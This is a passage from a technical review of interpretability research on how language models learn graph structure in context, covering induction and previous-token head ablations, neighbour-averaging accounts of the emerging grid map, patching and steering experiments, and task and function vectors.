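The weight of 7 was chosen to match the model's accuracy at 1,000 tokens, so the match is not evidence for the account. The cautious copier's curve starts nearly flat against the logarithm of $l$ and then steepens, so fitting two straight lines to it would give a transition. The context needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of words, which is a power law. Slow and fast phases that shift with the size of the graph are therefore compatible with plain copying. However, a real model need not follow this formula, and the cautious copier's curve bends gradually, whereas Park and colleagues describe a sudden change of slope.

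### Disabling the heads

Arditi tested whether the model depends on such a circuit. To find the heads, he gave the model sequences of 32 random tokens followed by the same 32 again, and ranked all 1,024 heads by how strongly they attended to the preceding token or to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence. He then set the output of the highest-ranked heads to zero while the model processed walks of 1,400 tokens.

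| Heads disabled | Accuracy after a long walk |
|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 |

The random heads came from outside both top-32 lists. Guessing evenly among the 16 words would score about 0.20. Both kinds of heads matter, and 3% of the model's heads account for most of the accuracy above guessing. As discussed earlier, zeroing a head can do more damage than removing its information, but zeroing the random heads lowered accuracy by only 0.05.

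Without the top induction heads, accuracy still improved as the walk got longer, but without the top previous-token heads, it levelled off early and stayed low.

The effects on the geometry also differed. The grid remained visible after Arditi disabled the 32 induction heads, but lost its spatial order when he disabled the 32 previous-token heads. With the induction heads disabled, the model got most of its predictions wrong even though the grid was still visible, so the grid is not sufficient for good predictions. It may still contribute to them, because the induction heads could be the part of the model that uses it. Disabling the previous-token heads removed both the grid and the accuracy, which fits two accounts. Previous-token heads might build a grid that the model needs, or they might supply the information needed for copying and produce the grid incidentally.

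### How averaging with neighbours makes a grid

Arditi proposes that the map is incidental and could arise from a previous-token head, which adds information about the preceding word to the hidden state of the current one. In a random walk the preceding word is always a neighbour, so every occurrence of "apple" picks up information about one of its neighbours. Averaged over many occurrences, the representation of "apple" becomes a mixture of "apple" and all of its neighbours.

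He tested the idea without any language model. He gave each of the 16 words a random vector $e_i$ of 4,096 numbers and applied one round of mixing:

$$\tilde e_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} e_j$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of neighbours of word $i$. Before the mixing, the first two principal components showed a shapeless cloud. Afterwards they showed a clear four-by-four grid.

The square of moon, star, raisin and plum shows why this works. Each word has two neighbours, and moon and raisin are at opposite corners. Long random vectors are almost perpendicular to one another, so if each has squared length $L$, all six pairs start with the same squared distance, $2L$. After one round of mixing, the difference between two neighbours is

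$$\tilde e_{\text{moon}} - \tilde e_{\text{star}} = \tfrac12\,(e_{\text{moon}} - e_{\text{star}} + e_{\text{plum}} - e_{\text{raisin}})$$

with squared length $L$. Moon and raisin have the same two neighbours, so the added parts cancel, and their squared distance is still $2L$. Sides of squared length $L$ and diagonals of squared length $2L$ make a perfect square. Its normalised Dirichlet energy is 0.5, compared with 0.67 before the mixing. Neighbours become more alike because each contains part of the other, and no search for the right arrangement takes place.

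Arditi also looked at individual hidden states in the real model, rather than averages. As mixing predicts, the hidden state for "math" tended to lie between the average for "math" and the average for the word before it, whether that word was "plane" or "egg".

The mixing rule is a large simplification. A real attention head passes the preceding hidden state through a learned matrix that keeps only part of it and may change that part substantially. The model also has many heads and feed-forward blocks that act on the result layer after layer.

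Arditi points out a more serious gap, which is that mixing alone doesn't explain why the grid becomes clearly visible only after many tokens. Previous-token heads work from the start of the sequence, so their mixing should produce the grid early. More averaging in longer contexts doesn't seem to explain the delay either, since Park and colleagues averaged over a window of at most 50 tokens however long the walk was. Induction heads can't be the main cause unless weaker ones take over, because the grid remained when Arditi disabled the top 32. They were a natural candidate because they have nothing to attend to until words recur, and the words they retrieve are also neighbours, so they could add further mixing as the walk goes on. Arditi refers instead to *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (Yang, Tanaka and Hu, 2025), which presents a theory in which representations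 converge both along the context and across layers.

### Moving words and removing the map

Testing the map's role directly requires changing the map and observing the model's answers, as Park and colleagues did in a preliminary experiment. In the hidden state of the last word, say "apple", they replaced the first two or three principal components with the average values for another word, say "sand". The table shows how often the model's most probable next word was then a neighbour of the new word.

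| Change to the last hidden state | Ring | Grid | Hexagonal lattice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Random vector | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Two components | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Three components | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.42 |

Park and colleagues describe this as evidence of some causal role but not a full explanation. The edit's effect is also ambiguous, because in a plot where every word has its own place, the coordinates for "sand" both locate it on the grid and identify it as "sand". If the edit makes the model treat the current word as "sand", an induction circuit will retrieve the neighbours of "sand" from the walk without using the map.

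*Priors in Time* (2025) found the graph most clearly in the part of the hidden state that a new analysis method could predict from the preceding text. For four of nine words, editing that part changed the model's predictions in a way consistent with the graph. Edits based on the other methods tested did this for none of the words.

Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, replicated the grid but removed the map instead of moving a word on it. With a fixed arrangement of words, the map lay in nearly the same plane across ten different walks. Ransome combined these planes into a three-dimensional subspace and deleted it from the running model.

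Average accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, while deleting a random three-dimensional subspace left it at 89.7%. As in the definition task, a random subspace is a weak control because it contains far less of the variation among the words than the targeted one. Accuracy may have fallen simply because the targeted deletion made the words harder to tell apart.

Ransome combined this deletion with Arditi's ablation. Disabling the top 32 copying heads, which seem to correspond to Arditi's previous-token heads, reduced accuracy to 28%, and deleting the subspace as well reduced it to 20%. Ransome compares this with a chance level of 18.8%, which assumes that the walk visits all words equally often. Since the walk favours words with more neighbours, an even guess scores 19.8%, so no measurable accuracy above chance remained. Because the losses add up, Ransome concludes that the map is a significant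 part of how these heads contribute to performance, and that other components help to build it. The losses could also add up because both interventions damage the same copying process at different points.

Another of Ransome's results supports the mixing account of where the map comes from. When the same words changed places on the grid, the map moved to an almost unrelated plane. This is expected if each representation is a word plus its neighbours, because new neighbours mean new directions. If the model instead made the map by adjusting each word's own vector towards a standard layout, the same words might be expected to use similar directions.

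### Two graphs in one prompt

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, tried to separate the two accounts by giving Llama-3.1-8B two graphs in the same prompt, a four-by-four grid and a ring of 16 words. They built each prompt from 100-token segments, each taken from a walk on one of the graphs, and varied the proportion of segments from each graph. They conclude that the model both copies from the prompt and infers the graph's structure. Their evidence comes from accuracy curves, the geometry of the model's representations and two interventions.

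In the accuracy curves, the model needed more context for the grid than for the ring. Kowalyshyn and colleagues interpret this as a preference for simpler structures, which they would not expect from copying. But the grid has 24 edges and the ring has 16, so a walk of the same length shows each edge of the grid less often, and that alone might make a model that copies need more context.

To study the geometry, they used the same 16 words in both graphs. When half of the segments came from each graph, the principal components showed both arrangements, in perpendicular subspaces. They argue that if the model had been copying local transitions, the two arrangements would have blended into one.

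Principal components are always perpendicular to one another, so two graphs that appear in different components will occupy perpendicular subspaces whatever mechanism produced them. Averaging with neighbours can also keep two graphs apart. Take seven words with random vectors. One ring links each word to the next, the other links it to the word two places on, and half the steps come from each. Mixing then multiplies a wave-like pattern with $k$ cycles around the first ring by

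$$1 + \tfrac12\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7} + \tfrac12\cos\frac{4\pi k}{7}$$

The one-cycle pattern arranges the words in the order of the first ring, and the three-cycle pattern arranges them in the order of the second. The table shows each pattern's variance if all of them start at 1.

| Arrangement of the words | Variance after mixing | Principal components |
|---|---|---|
| First ring ($k=1$) | 1.44 | 1 and 2 |
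| Second ring ($k=3$) | 0.74 | 3 and 4 |
| Neither ring ($k=2$) | 0.19 | 5 and 6 |

Local mixing alone puts each ring in its own plane. The result would be less tidy for a grid and a ring of 16 words, but two separate arrangements do not by themselves show that a model has inferred two graphs.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues measure the geometry with a normalised Dirichlet energy, which is lower when neighbours are closer together, and expect it to fall as the model learns the graph. On the ring it instead rose from 0.785 in a short context to 0.828 after 1,400 tokens, with a margin of 0.076 on the later figure. They nevertheless write that the geometry and the change in behaviour "move together". Unrelated vectors would average about 1.07 on a 16-word ring, so both values suggest some ring structure, but they give no sign that it became stronger. A ring could become clearer in the first two components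 while the other components grow less orderly, in which case the plot and the energy need separate explanations.

### Patching and steering between graphs

For the first intervention, Kowalyshyn and colleagues paired prompts from the grid with prompts from the ring that ended in the same word. At a single layer, they replaced the last hidden state in one run with the one from the same position in the other run. They measured how far the model's scores moved from the word's neighbours in the receiving prompt's graph towards its neighbours in the donor's graph, on a scale where 0 means no movement and 1 means a complete transfer.

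| Layer | Transfer of the donor's preference | Preference for edges absent from the receiving prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.598 | −2.814 |
| 26 | 0.860 | 0.492 |
| 30 | 0.987 | 2.000 |

The last column covers only valid neighbours in the donor's graph that never occurred next to the final word in the receiving prompt. The model favoured them by layer 26, which Kowalyshyn and colleagues take as evidence that the effect goes beyond replaying observed transitions.

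However, those edges were missing only from the receiving prompt. The donor run had processed 1,400 tokens from its own graph, and a walk of that length crosses each edge of a four-by-four grid about 58 times on average. Induction heads in the donor run could have retrieved the neighbours before layer 26, and the patch would then copy the finished prediction into the receiving run. Any mechanism should produce near-complete transfer at layer 30, because only one of the model's 32 layers remains.

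To steer the model, the researchers averaged its last hidden states over 1,000 contexts per graph, subtracted the ring average from the grid average, and added multiples of the difference to the last hidden state in new ring prompts. Adding five times the difference moved the model's preference 0.449 of the way from its value in the ring prompt to its value in the matching grid prompt. A random vector of the same length moved it 0.019, and a vector computed from shuffled labels moved it −0.006. Subtracting the difference moved the preference 0.192 in the opposite direction.

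Steering avoids the main problem with patching, because the same vector is used for all prompts and so cannot contain the answer to any particular one. It shows that the hidden states contain a signal that distinguishes grid contexts from ring contexts and affects predictions, but it is less clear what the signal represents. Central words on the grid occur twice as often as corner words and have more neighbours, whereas all words on the ring are equal in both respects. A vector that only made the grid's common words more probable could therefore improve the score without representing the graph. Steering was also much less effective for edges absent from the prompt, which are the ones that would distinguish knowledge of a graph from a record of observed steps.

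### Steps the model has never seen

The missing test would use an edge that appears nowhere in the model's context. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (Hosseini, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this, using Gemma-2-27B.

In Hosseini and colleagues' simpler task, the model read a walk over a grid of 36 words and then a short new walk. It gave valid neighbours higher scores after a long context than after a short one. The scores hardly changed when the new walk had already occurred once near the beginning, which they take as evidence that the model does not rely on copying alone. But a grid of this size has 60 edges, and a context of 1,024 tokens crosses each of them about 17 times, so one more occurrence would make little difference even to a model that only copied word pairs.

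Hosseini and colleagues' second task is harder to solve by copying from the context. The walk moves over a hidden grid of 16 nodes, each with four words of its own, and at each step the model sees one of the four at random. They kept certain pairs of words out of the context even though their nodes were neighbours. On these unseen transitions, the model still scored valid neighbours much higher after a long context than after a short one. It did somewhat better on transitions that were not withheld.

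Exact copying of word pairs can't explain this result. A more flexible form of copying might, because the four words at each node were similar in meaning, with animals at one node and foods at another. If one animal has been followed by several foods, the model may raise the score of another food simply because it resembles them. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* proves that induction circuits can give weight to partial matches, where only some positions in an earlier passage agree with the current one. Matching similar words goes beyond this proof but isn't implausible. Hosseini and colleagues did not intervene on the hidden states, so the role of the geometry in these predictions is unknown.

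They also measured geometry differently from the others, by how straight a path the successive hidden states follow. This path straightened as the context grew, in step with the scores of valid neighbours. The hidden states over the answers showed no such trend in ordinary prompts with separate demonstrations, such as countries and their capitals. Conclusions from random walks may therefore not apply to the definition task, whose demonstrations are also separate pairs.

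### Evidence from other kinds of models

Models with a different structure could help, because they may rely on copying to a different degree. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary models with models that apply the same block of layers repeatedly and models that grow during training by having their layers duplicated. At a reference size of 3 billion weights, disabling many induction heads harmed the other two kinds more than the ordinary models, both on tasks with demonstrations and in predicting later text.

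They also ran the grid task on all three kinds of models, but measured only accuracy there. If previous-token heads create the map by averaging, models with stronger previous-token heads should have stronger maps. If models need the map to answer, then among models with equally strong induction heads, those with stronger maps should be more accurate. Testing both predictions requires measuring head strength, map strength and accuracy on the same walks.

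*Induction in Both Directions* (2026) suggests another test. It studied small models that fill in masked words using the text on both sides, and found that their copying circuits begin with some heads that attend to the previous token and others that attend to the next. Averaging over both sides should still produce a grid, since the words just before and after a given word in a random walk are both its neighbours on the grid.

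Based on the ablations, copying is the best-supported explanation for most of Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy. Averaging with neighbours explains much of the map's shape, though not its timing. It is still unclear whether the map also contributes to the answers, because every intervention so far could have changed the model's information about the current word or carried over an answer that copying had already produced. A cleaner experiment would use unrelated words and a walk that never crosses one edge, such as the one between "apple" and "bird", while the other edges fix both words' places on the grid. A model that only copies would have no basis for predicting "bird" after "apple". If the model being tested did predict it, and stopped when researchers distorted the map without changing the words' identities, this would show that the map has a causal role that copying can't explain.

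## When a represented structure is used, and what added demonstrations change

Continuing a random walk is a poor test of whether a model uses its representation of the graph, because copying an earlier step always gives a valid answer. Lepori and colleagues therefore used two tasks that separate the walk from the question. In one, the model names a neighbour of the last word after a short delay, and in the other it applies a rule such as "two steps down". They tested Gemma-3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and OLMo-2 13B on both tasks, using grids and lines of 16 or 25 words.

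### A map that the model fails to use

In the delay task, the walk appears either in the model's own unfinished reply, which the model only has to continue, or in the user's message. In the second case, the model must begin a reply and write an answer marker before giving the next word, so a few tokens come between the walk and the prediction. For each model and graph, Lepori and colleagues chose the walk length, between 100 and 1,600 words, at which the hidden states best matched the graph.

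Across 1,000 assignments of words to positions, the models reliably gave a valid neighbour when the walk was in their own reply, but did poorly when it was in the user's message. A worse representation of the positions can't explain this difference, because both geometric measures, Dirichlet energy and distance correlation, were nearly the same in the two conditions and slightly better for the user's message. Lengthening every walk to 1,500 words did not help.

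The copying account in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* would predict this failure. When the model continues its own walk, the current token is the last word of the walk, and an induction head can retrieve a neighbour of that word. When the prompt ends with an answer marker, the current token is the marker, which has no neighbours. The model would then need two lookups instead of one, first to retrieve the last word of the walk and then to find what had followed it.

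In the rule task, pairs of words after the walk show the rule. The correct answer for "one step down" has appeared next to the query word in the walk, but the answer for "two steps down" usually hasn't, so copying a single step isn't enough. All four models did poorly, and their best results, about 40% for both rules, came from the 4-by-4 grid.

Even 40% accuracy may depend little on the map. For "one step down", picking at random among the query word's neighbours is right 33.3% of the time. For "two steps down", only eight words on this grid have another word two steps below them. The prompt pairs six of these with their answers and asks about a seventh, so the pairs and the query word use 13 of the 16 words. A model that avoids those 13 and guesses among the other three will be right a third of the time.

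Lepori and colleagues considered two reasons why a model with a good map might fail. It might not work out the rule from the pairs, or it might work out the rule but be unable to apply it to the map. To distinguish between these, they stated every word's coordinates explicitly, while keeping the pairs. Accuracy rose substantially, to above 75% for some models on the 4-by-4 grid. Those models could therefore learn the rule but had difficulty applying it to a map they had to infer. Others improved less, so they may also have had trouble learning the rule.

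The researchers also measured Dirichlet energy separately for the words in the walk and the same words in the pairs. The grid was less clear in the pairs. They take this as evidence that the model doesn't carry the map over to the pairs, where the task requires it. But averaging with neighbours would produce the same result, because the word before "apple" in the walk is one of its neighbours on the grid, whereas in a pair it is a label such as "Input:".

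Another possible explanation was that the models did not connect the pairs with the walk. Lepori and colleagues tested this by putting three worked tasks before the question, each with a 500-word walk and three pairs. The tasks were all on the same grid with the same words, but the models still did poorly.

Lepori and colleagues conclude from these results that representations learned in context are largely inert, meaning that the answer does not depend on them. The experiments support only the weaker claim that the map is not enough for a correct answer. The map could still influence the answer without making it correct, and they did not test this by altering the hidden states.

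Models that reason in writing before they answer can also work out the layout in text. Lepori and colleagues tested four such models from 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5) with walks of 1,500 words. Some had moderate success with one-step and two-step rules on lines, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. When given the layout outright, the two Gemini models solved the grid tasks almost perfectly. They could also usually report that a walk came from a 4-by-4 or 5-by-5 grid, although the grading was lenient and did not require them to place any words. Telling the models the size of the grid and the general form of the rule improved accuracy on the rule task but did not make it perfect.

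Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes did much better with written reasoning switched off, but Gemini 2.5 Pro generally did worse when limited to 128 reasoning tokens, its minimum.

### Whole example worlds as demonstrations

Matsutani and colleagues found that the same kind of task becomes easier with a different kind of demonstration. Each demonstration is a complete example world with its own walk, pairs illustrating "two steps to the right", and solved question. Each world reassigns the fruit names to positions, so the model can't copy an answer from one world to another, as it could in principle have done with the repeated words of Lepori and colleagues.

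The researchers tested six models with downloadable weights (Qwen3 with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-4-12B and Ministral-3-8B) and three closed models (Qwen3.7-Plus, Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Terra). The graphs were three rectangular grids, a grid with diagonals, and a grid whose edges wrap around. For the open models, they counted the highest-scoring word on the graph as the answer, so random guessing on a 16-word graph gives 6.25% accuracy.

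Accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations in every model, but the gains shrank as the number approached 32. Demonstrations also helped when their worlds had a different shape from the world in the question. GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80% with 32 demonstrations, even with its written reasoning turned off.

Accuracy may level off partly because the walk in the question leaves out some links. The walk has only 48 to 80 words, so it crosses each of the 24 links in a 4-by-4 grid fewer than three times on average and will often miss some. Extra demonstrations come from other worlds, so they can't supply the missing links.

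### How much comes from eliminating candidates

Demonstrations can also teach a shortcut. After a few example worlds, a model could learn that the answer is always a word that does not appear in the pairs. On the 4-by-4 grid, this again leaves three candidates, and choosing among them at random gives 33.3% accuracy.

To measure this, Matsutani and colleagues split accuracy into two factors:

$$\text{accuracy} = P(\text{one of the three candidates}) \times P(\text{correct} \mid \text{one of the three candidates})$$

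Suppose demonstrations raise the first factor from 40% to 90% while the second stays at 40%. Accuracy more than doubles, from 16% to 36%, although the model is no better at navigating the grid. In the real models, both factors rose. The second exceeded 33.3% modestly in Llama-3.2-3B and by a wide margin in larger models, especially the closed ones. Matsutani and colleagues accept that elimination accounts for much, but not all, of the improvement.

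The second factor can also rise when the model doesn't apply the rule. "Two steps to the right" maps words in the left half of the grid to words in the right half. The three candidates are the correct answer, another word from the right half, and a word from the left half. A model that uses the walk to tell which candidates lie near the known answers can discard the left-hand word and reach 50% by guessing between the other two. This takes some knowledge of the graph, but much less than applying the rule does. An accuracy above 80% is well above what either shortcut can reach on this grid.

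Shuffling the final walk keeps the same words but destroys the information about which words are neighbours, so it tests how much accuracy depends on the graph. Accuracy fell clearly in the closed models but stayed nearly as high in the three Qwen3 models, so most of the Qwen3 models' improvement doesn't depend on the graph. This matters for what follows because nearly all the detailed measurements of hidden states come from these Qwen3 models.

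Accuracy dropped substantially when the researchers removed either the walks or the pairs from the demonstrations, or replaced the answers in the pairs with random words. Elimination could explain most of these drops too, since a model can learn that shortcut only from a world that both lists the words and shows which ones the pairs use up.

### What moves while the grid stays the same

The grid is about as easy to recover from the final walk's hidden states with many demonstrations as with none. The next table gives figures for Qwen3-4B on the 4-by-4 grid, averaged over five repetitions. The probe score is AUROC, where guessing gives 0.5.

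| Layer | Probe score, 0 demonstrations | Probe score, 16 demonstrations | Probe trained with 0, tested with 16 | Subspace overlap, 0 and 16 | Subspace overlap, 16 and 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.83 |
| 36 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.88 |

A probe trained separately for each setting does equally well in both, to within 0.02. The directions these probes use differ considerably between 0 and 16 demonstrations, particularly in later layers, and differ much less between 16 and 32. The relations among the words are therefore stable from the start, while their directions change at first and then settle.

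Probes trained with 16 and with 32 demonstrations learned nearly the same directions. Duplicated information can make two probes learn different directions, so it does not seem to be the main reason for the low overlaps. However, these two probes share the same questions, which makes their directions more likely to match.

The term "relocation", used by Matsutani and colleagues, overstates the change, because much of the grid must still be available in the old directions. At layer 36, the probe trained without demonstrations still scores 0.66 when tested with 16 demonstrations, and its margin over guessing is about 65% of the new probe's. At layer 20, it is about 80%.

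Layer 36 is also the last layer of Qwen3-4B, so no later attention head can carry information from the walk to the position of the answer. The largest change in the table therefore can't affect the answer. The model uses the layer-36 hidden state over a word in the walk only to predict the next word of the walk. If relocation helps the model answer, it must do so in earlier layers, where it is smaller.

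### Shot vectors, task vectors and function vectors

Matsutani and colleagues call the average shift of the words, mentioned earlier, the shot vector:

$$\Delta \bar h = \text{mean over the words of the final walk of } \big(h^{(n)} - h^{(0)}\big)$$

where $h^{(n)}$ is a word's hidden state with $n$ demonstrations. The shot vector is nearly perpendicular to the directions that carry the grid, though a random direction would be as well.

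Earlier research had found other vectors that summarise demonstrations. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that a model processes a prompt in two steps. The early layers compress the demonstrations $S$ into a single vector $\theta$, which represents the task, and the later layers apply that vector to the query $x$:

$$T([S, x]) = f(x;\ \theta), \qquad \theta = \mathcal{A}(S)$$

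Here $T$ is the whole model, $\mathcal{A}$ the early step and $f$ the later one. This holds only if $\theta$ does not depend on the query and the later layers do not need the demonstrations. Hendel and colleagues enforced both conditions. Suppose the demonstrations are "apple → red" and "lime → green" and the query is "corn".

1. They ran the model on the demonstrations followed by a dummy query, "plum →".
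2. They saved the hidden state at the last arrow after a middle layer. This is the task vector.
3. They ran the model on "corn →" alone, with no demonstrations, and replaced the hidden state at the arrow with the saved one at the same layer.

If the vector contains the task, the model should answer "yellow". Across 18 simple tasks and seven models, this procedure preserved about 80–90% of normal accuracy. Without the vector, the models were right 10–20% of the time.

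In another experiment, LLaMA models received demonstrations of one task and the task vector of another. When the demonstrations were of giving the last item of a list and the vector was for giving the first, the model gave the first item 78% of the time. The model therefore relied mainly on the vector, even though its later layers had access to the demonstrations.

A function vector is a more selective version of the same idea. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that bring the task to the last position. They gave the model prompts with shuffled answers, replaced the output of one head with its average output on correct prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. For GPT-J, a model with 448 heads, they kept the ten with the largest effects and summed their average outputs:

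$$v_t = \sum_{(\ell, j) \in A} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

where $\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$ is the average output of head $j$ in layer $\ell$ on task $t$, and $A$ is the set of selected heads. They then added $v_t$ to the hidden state at the last position of a new prompt. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, for queries that the model can answer with ten demonstrations.

| Model | Prompt | Accuracy without the vector | Accuracy with the vector |
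|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | No demonstrations | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-J | Shuffled answers | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | No demonstrations | 8.2% | 83.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | Shuffled answers | 52.3% | 96.5% |

When GPT-J had no demonstrations, adding the average of the entire hidden state raised accuracy only to 9.5%, so selecting the heads matters a lot. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After a phrase such as 'The word "x", means', GPT-J produced the word's antonym in 55.2% of cases with the antonym vector and 1.5% without it.

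Opiełka and colleagues identified the same function-vector heads when they copied activations from open-ended prompts into multiple-choice ones, so these heads drive the answer in both formats. However, *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) found that instructions and demonstrations produce different function vectors, which involve only partly overlapping mechanisms and work best together.

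It is less clear how several demonstrations combine to form a vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of the demonstrations. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that such a sum approximates function vectors well across tasks and models. They also found that each demonstration's contribution depends on the demonstrations before it, which is consistent with the results on ambiguous past tenses in Gemma-2 2B.

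The shot vector differs from both in where it occurs and in what researchers have shown about it. Task and function vectors occur at the last position, where the model is about to answer, and researchers have changed the answers to new prompts by inserting these vectors. The shot vector occurs at the words of the walk, before the question. Matsutani and colleagues found that it is nearly perpendicular to the task vector in the same model, so the two are not the same direction, but again this shows little more.

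Matsutani and colleagues did not insert the shot vector into a prompt without demonstrations. If doing so raised accuracy, it would show that the shift helps the model use the grid. Without that test, the shift could also be a side effect of a longer prompt, and the useful change might happen at the answer position. Demonstrations could create a task vector there that makes the model use the walk, wherever the grid lies.

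### Erasing the grid

To test whether answers depend on the grid, Matsutani and colleagues removed it from the hidden states of the words in the final walk. They did this after every layer, in 20 rounds with a new probe each time. As a control, they removed random directions perpendicular to those of the grid, scaling each removal to change the hidden state as much as removing the grid did. This control is stricter than the random subspaces in the definition task.

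They then compared the harm at 0 and 16 demonstrations. The table shows how far the log-probability of the correct answer fell, averaged here over the five graphs.

| Model | Grid removed, 0 demonstrations | Grid removed, 16 demonstrations | Random removal, 0 demonstrations | Random removal, 16 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.134 | 0.125 | 0.269 | 0.092 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.108 | 0.061 | 0.143 | 0.044 |
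| Qwen3-14B | 0.012 | 0.062 | 0.116 | 0.050 |

Matsutani and colleagues found that removing the grid did less harm than removing random directions when there were no demonstrations, but more harm when there were 16. The difference shifted in this direction in all 15 combinations of model and graph, and the shift was statistically significant in 12. They conclude that demonstrations make models use the grid more, though still only partially.

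The change comes almost entirely from the control, random removal, which became less harmful in all 15 combinations. Removing the grid became more harmful in only eight, and its average harm across all 15 hardly changed, from 0.085 to 0.083. In absolute terms, only the 14-billion-parameter model clearly depended more on the grid with demonstrations than without them.

There is still a case for the researchers' reading. As in the definition task, the correct answer may lose less log-probability simply because it was more probable to begin with. Demonstrations may also make the model more robust in general. If either were the whole explanation, the harm from both kinds of removal should have fallen by roughly the same proportion. For Qwen3-4B, the harm from random removal fell by about two thirds. The same proportional fall would have reduced the harm from removing the grid to about 0.05, but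 it stayed at 0.125, as one would expect if the model had come to rely on the grid more.

The effect is small. When log-probability falls by 0.125, the correct answer loses about 12% of its probability, and when it falls by 0.06, the loss is about 6%. This fits the finding that Qwen3 models do nearly as well with a shuffled walk. But these losses could be underestimates, because the erasure was incomplete and the model may have used what remained. In Qwen3-4B with 16 demonstrations, a new probe still scored 0.68 at layer 20 after all 20 rounds of erasure, compared with 0.76 before, and 0.69 at layer 36, compared with 0.74.

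The statistical comparison covers only 0 and 16 demonstrations, so it can't show whether the model's use of the represented structure levels off, or whether it levels off when accuracy does.

### Where the model looks for the answer

Other measurements suggest how demonstrations might lead the model to use the grid. Matsutani and colleagues compared how much attention the last position before the answer gives to the walk and to the pairs illustrating the rule. The walk received a larger share with 16 demonstrations than with none, especially in the middle and later layers. The same was true when they weighted attention by the size of the vectors it carries forward.

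More demonstrations also changed the hidden states over the pairs. Their normalised Dirichlet energy fell, so the states for neighbouring words on the grid moved closer together. A probe trained on the walk also became better at finding neighbours among the words in the pairs, where Lepori and colleagues had found the grid to be degraded. The geometry therefore stayed the same for the words in the walk but changed for the same words in the pairs.

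This offers a more specific account of what added demonstrations do. On this account, the model builds the grid from the walk with or without demonstrations, but with them it brings more of the grid to the pairs, where it has to work out the rule. The measurements don't establish that this improves the answers. Blocking attention from the pairs to the walk would test that directly. If the account is right, this should remove more of the accuracy gained from demonstrations than blocking an equal amount of attention elsewhere. The test would be especially useful on an open-weights model comparable to the closed ones, since elimination explains less of the gain in the strongest models.

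### Puzzles, websites and Othello

Matsutani and colleagues also gave Qwen, Gemma and Ministral models demonstrations from other "worlds" in more practical tasks. In ARC-AGI, which is unrelated to the ARC science questions mentioned earlier, each puzzle has a hidden rule that turns one coloured grid into another. Each demonstration was a complete puzzle with a different rule. In Mind2Web, the model had to give the next action on a web page, and the demonstrations came from other websites. In the Othello task, the model read a list of moves without being told the name of the game, and had to give a legal next move.

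Models performed better with demonstrations than without them on all these tasks. How much of the improvement can be attributed to representing a world depends on how well simpler strategies perform.

| Task | Measure | Simple strategy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Share of cells correct | Copy the input grid | 51.44% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Share of cells correct | Fill the grid with one colour | 37.36% |
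| ARC-AGI-2 | Share of cells correct | Copy the input grid | 57.24% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Share of cells correct | Fill the grid with one colour | 16.53% |
| Othello | Legal moves | Choose any empty square | 41.36% |
| Othello | Legal moves | Choose any square | 15.89% |

Matsutani and colleagues scored ARC-AGI by individual cells because these models rarely solved a whole puzzle. A model that learned from the demonstrations only that the output usually resembles the input would get more than half of the cells right. In Othello, a few example games show that the next move is never a square already on the list of moves. A model that learned only this could improve from 16% to 41% without representing the position on the board, much as elimination raises accuracy on the fruit grid. Demonstrations from other worlds are therefore useful, but because the researchers did not examine hidden states in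 these tasks, we don't know whether the demonstrations work by getting the model to use a structure it represents.

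## Conversations and other kinds of context

In the definition task, the relations among concepts stayed much the same whichever definitions came first, but every prompt was a list in the same format. A conversation is a harder test because each turn can change the subject, the claims made so far and the model's role. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this mainly on the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. Within a few turns, the model's representations of some true and false answers swapped positions.

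### Finding a direction for factuality

Lampinen and colleagues used yes/no questions. The correct answer was "yes" for half of them and "no" for the other half. Generic questions covered basic science ("Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?") or the model itself ("Are you a large language model?"). Other questions were about the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences).

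The model received each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and the researchers recorded the hidden state over the answer. This let them compare both answers, including the one the model would not have given. They trained a linear probe on 90% of the generic questions to separate correct answers from incorrect ones, and summarised its performance on any set of questions as a margin:

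$$\text{margin} = \sum_{q} \big[\phi(q, a^+) - \phi(q, a^-)\big]$$

Here $\phi$ is the probe's score, $a^+$ the correct answer and $a^-$ the incorrect one. If "No" scores 2 for the question about sound and "Yes" scores −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If the two scores are swapped, it adds −3. The margin's sign is easier to interpret than its size, because the sum grows with the number of questions.

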